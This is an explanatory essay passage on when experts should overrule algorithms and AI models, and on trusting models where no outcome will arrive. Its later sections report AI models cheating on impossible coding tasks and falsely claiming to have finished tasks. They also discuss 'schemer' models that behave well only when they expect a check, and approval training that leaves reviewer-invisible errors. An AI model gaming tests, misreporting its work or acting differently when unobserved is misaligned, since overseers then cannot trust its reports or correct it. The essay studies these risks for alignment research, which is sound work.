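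Experts can also make the same mistake as a model without having seen its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* looked at consultations in which an AI's suggested diagnosis was wrong. Doctors who saw the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran unseen in the background, doctors still gave its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance, but because doctors often made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer, even an expert's independent agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

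### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

Long before modern AI, researchers were studying when an expert should overrule a formula. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a patient would improve. Such a formula combines a few facts using fixed weights. The results strongly favored the formulas.

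In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reported similar results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that covered 136 comparisons. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the 1996 preface to Meehl's book, where Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of these studies favored the clinicians. Most of the studies had experts and formulas judge separately, so they show which is better alone, but not whether an expert who can see a formula's answer should sometimes overrule it.

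Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes override a formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the movies tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The doctor should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include one, but anyone can see that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely.

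Most additional facts are much less decisive. If the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go, the odds are 9 to 1. If looking tired is twice as common among people who stay home as among people who go, then seeing that he looks tired halves the odds to 9 to 2. That is still an 82% chance that he will go, so someone who overrides the formula because he looks tired will usually be wrong. For a formula with confidence *p*, a fact justifies reversing a yes/no prediction only if it is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as common when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. That threshold is 9 at 90% confidence but only 1.5 at 60%. The rule assumes that the formula is calibrated, that it doesn't already use the fact, and that both kinds of error are equally serious.

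### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

American bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and many see an algorithm's recommendation first. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did better by overruling it. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges detained 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have detained.

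A judge who detains more people will see fewer defendants miss court or commit new crimes, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of every 100 defendants, for example, they estimated the misconduct rate for the 70 with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those 70, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. Because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, more lenient judges had released similar defendants, and the researchers estimated the missing rates from how those defendants behaved.

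Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones.

The best judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the others, and they did so for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail, while the weaker judges put more on race and other demographic factors. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After one of them heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants soon fell by about 12 percentage points. The evidence about the judges'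 reasons is only suggestive, but it matches Meehl's example, in that the good overrides seem to have relied on relevant facts the algorithm lacked.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a contrasting result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation based mainly on the defendant's age and criminal record. Judges departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to make a more lenient decision. Always following it would have required cash bail from many more people who would not have committed a new crime. Showing judges the recommendation did not significantly change the accuracy of their decisions.

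The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges could tell risky defendants from safe ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the algorithm's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. A judge who can't rank defendants any better than the algorithm may still be right to overrule it when its recommendations are too strict. Whether they are too strict depends on how bad each kind of error is. The Dane County data clearly favor the judge only if requiring unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, they favor neither side. These results are provisional, because the trial's final data were not yet available.

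### People working with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). Hedges' *g* measures the difference in performance in standard deviations.

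The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Working together improved on both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person to a better AI made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Both effects appeared in one experiment in their collection, which used the same design for two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On classifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

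Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because participants rarely had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the analysis included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback they did worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. Explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback and worse results when they didn't. None of these studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain the pattern. If Berger and colleagues are right, hurricane forecasters,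 who see the outcome within days, have a much better chance of learning when to override than radiologists, who may never hear what happened to a woman they cleared.

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. This second error makes a radiologist too confident when the AI agrees with her.

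Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists, because most of these chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI may therefore have partly been matching the panel's habits.

In several studies, people and AI did better when they judged separately and their answers were then combined. *Beyond AI advice* found in ten datasets that people who saw the AI's advice tended to keep their first answer whether or not the AI was right. According to the paper, using an independent human as a tiebreaker worked better because tiebreakers tended to confirm the AI's correct answers, which were far more common than its wrong ones. Tiebreakers also accepted more of the wrong answers, so the method suits an AI that is usually right. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives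 make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining people and AI diagnosed written cases more accurately than either alone, because the two made different errors.

Two other experiments differ on whether people can improve on an AI that outperforms them. In the diagnostic trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with AI. The AI alone scored 87%, so the clinicians added no detectable benefit. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered quiz questions. The people alone got little more than a third right and the best AI about three quarters, but the teams got 81.7%. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AIs' answers.

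### Overrides that the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for overriding a model when the expert knows a relevant fact that the model doesn't have. The best bail judges seem to have done this, and clinical history improved the diagnoses of the radiologists in Agarwal's study even though AI predictions did not. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, describes teams of specialists who rejected the standard treatment an AI recommended because of a patient's other illnesses, past side effects or wishes. But the studies in that review mostly measured agreement between the AI and the specialists, and agreement doesn't show which plan was better for the patient.

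College advising provides weaker support. In a randomized trial at Georgia State University, advisers used an algorithm to help decide which students to contact. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an estimate that about two-thirds of their interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive evidence that the advisers' own choices helped students.

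An expert also has good reason to override when she can check the point herself, as Pelrine could when he saw that KataGo's ring could not be saved, or as a biologist can when a sharp map shows an atom somewhere other than where the model predicted. A third reason is a record showing that experts do better on that kind of question, as hurricane forecasters did in 2025 when predicting how strong eastern Pacific storms would be. Finally, an expert may accept a model's prediction but disagree about which error is worse, as the Dane County judges may have done. Accuracy figures alone can't show that such an override is wrong.

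Overrides based on a general impression do much worse. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for early cancer in Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. They wrongly rejected a correct AI suggestion in 16% of about 1,030 decisions and correctly overrode a wrong one in only 5%, so roughly three of every four overrides were mistakes.

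In the ear study, when professors and senior residents rejected the AI's recommendation, their final diagnosis was right in 25 of 56 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for junior residents. Most rejections therefore ended in a wrong diagnosis, but the clinicians would not necessarily have done better by always accepting the AI's recommendation. There were more than two possible diagnoses, so when a clinician was wrong, the AI could have been wrong too. Accepting every recommendation would have given between 379 and 450 correct diagnoses in the 499 disputed cases, while the clinicians' own choices gave 412.

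Experts also sometimes follow an AI that is wrong, and telling them to override less would not solve that problem. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians kept trusting the classification although the results they saw contradicted it. In one experiment, they did not notice that the treatment had no effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Counts of overrides don't include such mistakes, because the expert never objected.

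Most of this evidence concerns older or simpler systems. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled were published between January 2020 and June 2023, the bail decisions date from 2016 to 2020, and the AI in the chest X-ray study dates from 2019. Today's models are more accurate, so careless overrides should do more harm. They can also read more of a patient's or defendant's file, so some facts that only the expert used to know will no longer justify an override.

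Records of real overrides that include the expert's reason and the eventual outcome are even scarcer. Angelova and colleagues had to infer the judges' reasons from court data and a survey, and could observe misconduct only among released defendants. A hospital could collect better evidence by asking doctors to write down any relevant fact the AI lacked each time they overrode it. Researchers could then compare the outcomes of overrides where the doctor named such a fact with those where the doctor did not.

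## Trusting a model where no outcome will arrive

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right to override a model. On other questions, nobody ever finds out. A doctor who gives a patient one drug can't learn what another would have done for the same patient, and no calculation will ever give the exact value of AlphaGo's move 37. The main reason to defer to a model on such questions is that it has done well on others. The argument has four steps:

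1. On contested questions that later evidence settled, the model was right more often than the experts.
2. The questions that nothing will settle are of the same kind.
3. The model is therefore probably right more often than the experts on those questions too.
4. So people should defer to the model when it disagrees with the experts there.

People often reason this way, and it can be sensible. A taxi driver who follows her app onto the back streets never learns how long the ring road would have taken. But if she had spent a month testing the app's estimates whenever she doubted them, and they had nearly always been right, she would have good reason to follow it without testing it.

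### Justified belief without insight

The best-known philosophical defense of trusting opaque systems is Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), which argues for a position called computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, most people are justified in trusting their eyesight without knowing how it works.

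Durán and Jongsma imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way no doctor can follow. They argue that doctors are justified in believing its results if the program is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on the model's simplifications, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgment. Because the track record is only part of this evidence, their argument is stronger than one based only on past successes.

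They also argue that demanding an explanation doesn't solve the problem. A second program might produce a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a diagnosis, but doctors would then need a reason to believe the heat map is accurate. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that many critics questioned whether reliability can replace transparency.

*Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) applies a similar view to science, using AlphaFold2 as its example. It argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have tested it and established that it is reliable in the relevant context. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) is more doubtful. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and most philosophers in the field think this requires trust in people who can be held accountable, which an AI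 system cannot be.

The people who tested AlphaFold2 can be held accountable, and they had laboratory structures to compare with its predictions. That answers much of Koskinen's worry for ordinary proteins, but it helps less where nobody can run such a test, because then there is no tester to trust.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers whether an AI that is more reliable than its users should count as an authority whose answers replace their own reasons. He prefers a "total evidence" view, in which users weigh the AI's answer along with their other reasons. For instance, a biologist with a sharp map of a protein should not discard the map just because AlphaFold is usually right.

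Durán and Jongsma argue that believing a model's output is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both may accept the program's estimate and still disagree about which risk is worse.

### What a clean record proves

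Suppose a model answers 100 questions drawn at random from some pool, and later evidence shows that it got every one right. If its true error rate in that pool is *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

A model with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of a clean record, so a model that makes occasional mistakes can easily have one. At a 3% error rate, the chance falls to just under 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. Higher rates are possible, but they would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

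For *n* cases without a mistake, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases. One mistake among the original 100 would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

An error rate of 3% would be excellent for many purposes, but the questions on which a model and an expert disagree are harder than average. By the formula for disagreements, a model that is right 97% of the time would be right in about 78% of its disagreements with an expert who is right 90% of the time, if their errors are independent. If the expert were also right 97% of the time, the model would be right in half of them.

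The remaining errors also matter more when nothing will reveal them. At a 3% error rate, a model that answers 1,000 unsettled questions will get about 30 wrong, and nobody will know which. A plan that depends on 100 of those answers all being correct has about a 5% chance of working.

Few systems have a record of disputes with experts good enough to support even the first step of the argument. DeepMind's hurricane model has one for storm tracks but not for the strength of eastern Pacific storms. In the German screening study, the AI's lone objections were no more reliable than the radiologists'.

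### Why settled questions may be different

The 3% bound applies only to questions from the same pool as the 100 that were checked. Questions that people can't settle often lack the features that make others checkable, such as a quick result or an exact measurement. A model may also learn more easily about things that people can measure.

Good performance on one question doesn't always carry over to a closely related one. The European weather centre's AI model forecast the tracks of storms well but not their strength, and KataGo's weakness on ring positions was hard to predict from its record in ordinary games.

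Most of the systems in these cases were also trained on the kind of outcome later used to judge them. AlphaGo's value network learned from the results of games, DeepMind's cyclone model from past storms, and AlphaFold2 from protein structures determined in the laboratory. Their successes show how well a model can learn to predict an outcome from thousands of examples of it.

If no outcome will arrive, developers have no examples labeled with the outcome and must train the model on a substitute. The first Epic Sepsis Model shows the risk, because it learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis rather than when the illness began.

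The general-purpose models that disproved two conjectures in 2026 had no existing answers to learn from, but mathematicians could check the disproofs and accept them without deferring to the models.

When no outcome will arrive, people often rely on human approval to judge advice, plans and research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the human judges make systematic mistakes. It focuses on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and argues that training a model for approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

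Suppose, as an invented example, that in every 100 answers a model makes ten mistakes that reviewers notice and ten that they overlook. Training on the reviewers' approval removes nine of the mistakes they notice and none of the others. The approval rate rises from 90% to 99%, while the share of correct answers rises from 80% to only 89%. Reviewers used to catch half of the model's mistakes, but now they catch one of the remaining 11.

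Bowkis and colleagues also warn that several studies may make the same mistake, as AI judges often do. If ten papers that suggest a new AI system is safe all rely on the same false assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one. A large body of research by copies of one model could therefore seem to provide much stronger evidence than it does.

### When a model expects no check

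KataGo has no information about whether anyone will review its moves. A capable language model can read its instructions and may infer whether a question has a known answer. It could then behave differently on questions that nobody can check.

Suppose one model always tries to give the right answer, while another does so whenever it expects a check and otherwise gives whatever answer best serves some other goal. They behave identically on every question they recognize as checkable, so training on those questions rewards both equally, and a clean record on them can't distinguish the two. Someone who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is of the second type should still think so after it answers 10,000 such questions perfectly.

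AI safety researchers use "schemer" for a model that strategically pursues a hidden objective, but a model can also mislead people without any long-term plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from earlier in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. The developers noticed because the tests had known answers.

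A useful test must look uncheckable to the model even though researchers know the answer. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests using organizations' unpublished research, or keeping past discoveries out of a model's training data and asking it to make them again. It also proposes varying how closely people supervise a model in training, then measuring how its behavior changes on harder tasks. If quality falls sharply when supervision is weaker, it will probably also fall on tasks that no one can supervise.

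These tests fail if the model recognizes them. Redwood Research's proposals assume that developers have dealt with scheming by other means, such as studying the model's internal workings, which is an unsolved problem.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A more hopeful possibility is that a model can learn to do better than the people who train it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human teacher:

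1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it answer new questions, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model on the small model's answers, including the mistakes.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do.
4. They compared all three on questions whose answers they knew.

Their measure, performance gap recovered, is:

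(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the small model's accuracy, *s* is the large model's accuracy when taught by the small model, and *c* is the large model's accuracy when taught with correct answers. If these are 60%, 81% and 90%, the large model taught by the small one recovers 21 of a possible 30 points, or 70%.

The large models consistently did better than their teachers. When GPT-4 was trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, using a method that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers, it reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This is probably because a large model has already learned much about a task, so the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do.

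The experiment gives some support to trusting a model beyond its teachers' ability, but the result was much weaker when the large model had to learn which chatbot responses people prefer. Judging advice is more like that task than like answering a question with a fixed answer. Burns and colleagues also noted that large models may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because the text they train on is full of human mistakes. The researchers could measure the gain only because they knew the correct answers.

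*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, finds that the method is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and the training objective. The teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and too much training makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes. In one setting, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Where those assumptions hold, the student's disagreement would be a sign of improvement, but nobody can confirm the improvement on a question with no available answer.

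Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes a way to extend this approach. If researchers can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 will manage level 3. The inference is reasonable if difficulty increases smoothly, but Carlsmith notes that it fails for a scheming model, which could do well on level 2 because it expects researchers to check its answers.

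### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Experts can also avoid blind deference by learning the concepts a model uses, so that they can judge its reasons. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program on which Leela is modeled. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to particular plans, and kept those that contained something absent from human games and that a second AI system could learn from examples.

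Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, took part in the study:

1. Each tried to find the best move in several positions illustrating three or four of these ideas.
2. Each then saw AlphaZero's move and its main calculations for the same positions.
3. Each tried new positions illustrating the same ideas.

All four did better the second time. Judging by their percentages, the first went from 0 of 12 correct to 5, the second from 4 of 12 to 7, the third from 3 of 12 to 5, and the fourth from 6 of 16 to 7. Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24.

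In one position, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen for a knight and bishop several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster preferred White's position and could explain why the detour was clever, so he no longer had to accept the move merely because AlphaZero had chosen it.

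The study is weak evidence that the grandmasters became better players. "Correct" meant matching AlphaZero's move, so a player who learned to imitate its mistakes would also have scored higher. The new positions may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's help. One idea, giving up material to gain space, didn't transfer. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but rejected its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues also found that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

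Teaching experts a model's ideas is a more trustworthy test of those ideas with AlphaZero than with a model trained to win approval, because nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded moves for seeming convincing to grandmasters. A language model trained on human ratings may have learned to give reasons that experts like, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the reasons are good. Chess players can also test an idea in later games or with another engine, while experts in a field without outcomes can only judge whether the idea makes sense.

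### Handing research over to AI

The dispute matters in practice for alignment research, because developers may soon rely on AI to judge whether more powerful AI systems are safe. They can't check those judgments by releasing a system and waiting to see whether it causes a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the field therefore lacks the trial and error by which most sciences correct their mistakes.

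Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because people can judge the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. The two kinds of evidence interact. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi because he doubts the suspect could have invented it, but the same alibi would be less convincing from a much cleverer suspect.

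Carlsmith also separates research by how people can check it. Some work improves a metric, and some makes predictions that experiments can test. People judge conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, mainly by thinking about whether it is right, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. He proposes using AI first for work that people can check, including research on how models generalize, and using the results to learn how far to trust AI on the rest. This is a better plan than deferring on everything at once, but a mistake about generalization could carry over into every judgment that relies on it.

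Redwood Research uses "deferring" more broadly to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors and managing the risks. It argues that this may become hard to avoid as AI gets faster and more capable than the people supervising it. It hopes that a trustworthy enough initial system will make later ones more trustworthy, and guesses that with a good start the chance of managing the risks is above 90%. But it calls deferring in a rush hugely risky and would prefer more time.

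Joshua Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, also favors a handover in small steps. In the comments, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI's arguments. He imagined a foundation whose judges always give prizes to essays that reassure them. An AI trained on their choices would learn to be reassuring, whether or not its reassurances were true.

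Clymer answered that a large jump could be avoided: an AI that faithfully imitates an expert doing three months of work could build and test one that imitates an expert doing six months, and so on. Another commenter objected that many short pieces of work can't replace one long one.

Errors could also accumulate. If each handover had a 3% chance of going wrong, ten in a row would all succeed only 74% of the time. Clymer hopes that each system would repair its predecessor's small mistakes, but doesn't know whether this would happen. He agrees that the main problem left for humans is preventing AI systems from faking good behavior.

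Some writers would defer to AI even on questions that may never have a measurable answer. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Testing their moral decisions is difficult because the people judging them may hold mistaken values themselves.

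Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligent AI could work. But he is alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that they will, according to Tom Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026 for the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

Rejecting the argument for deference doesn't show that the experts are right. Clymer points out that the alternative to relying on AI is relying on humans, who also make mistakes. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. On a question that no experiment will settle, the experts' accuracy is as untested as the model's. People know more about how human skill carries over from one problem to another, and a human colleague's motives are usually easier to judge. That is a reason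 to give experts' views more weight on unfamiliar questions, but it gets weaker as researchers learn how AI systems generalize.
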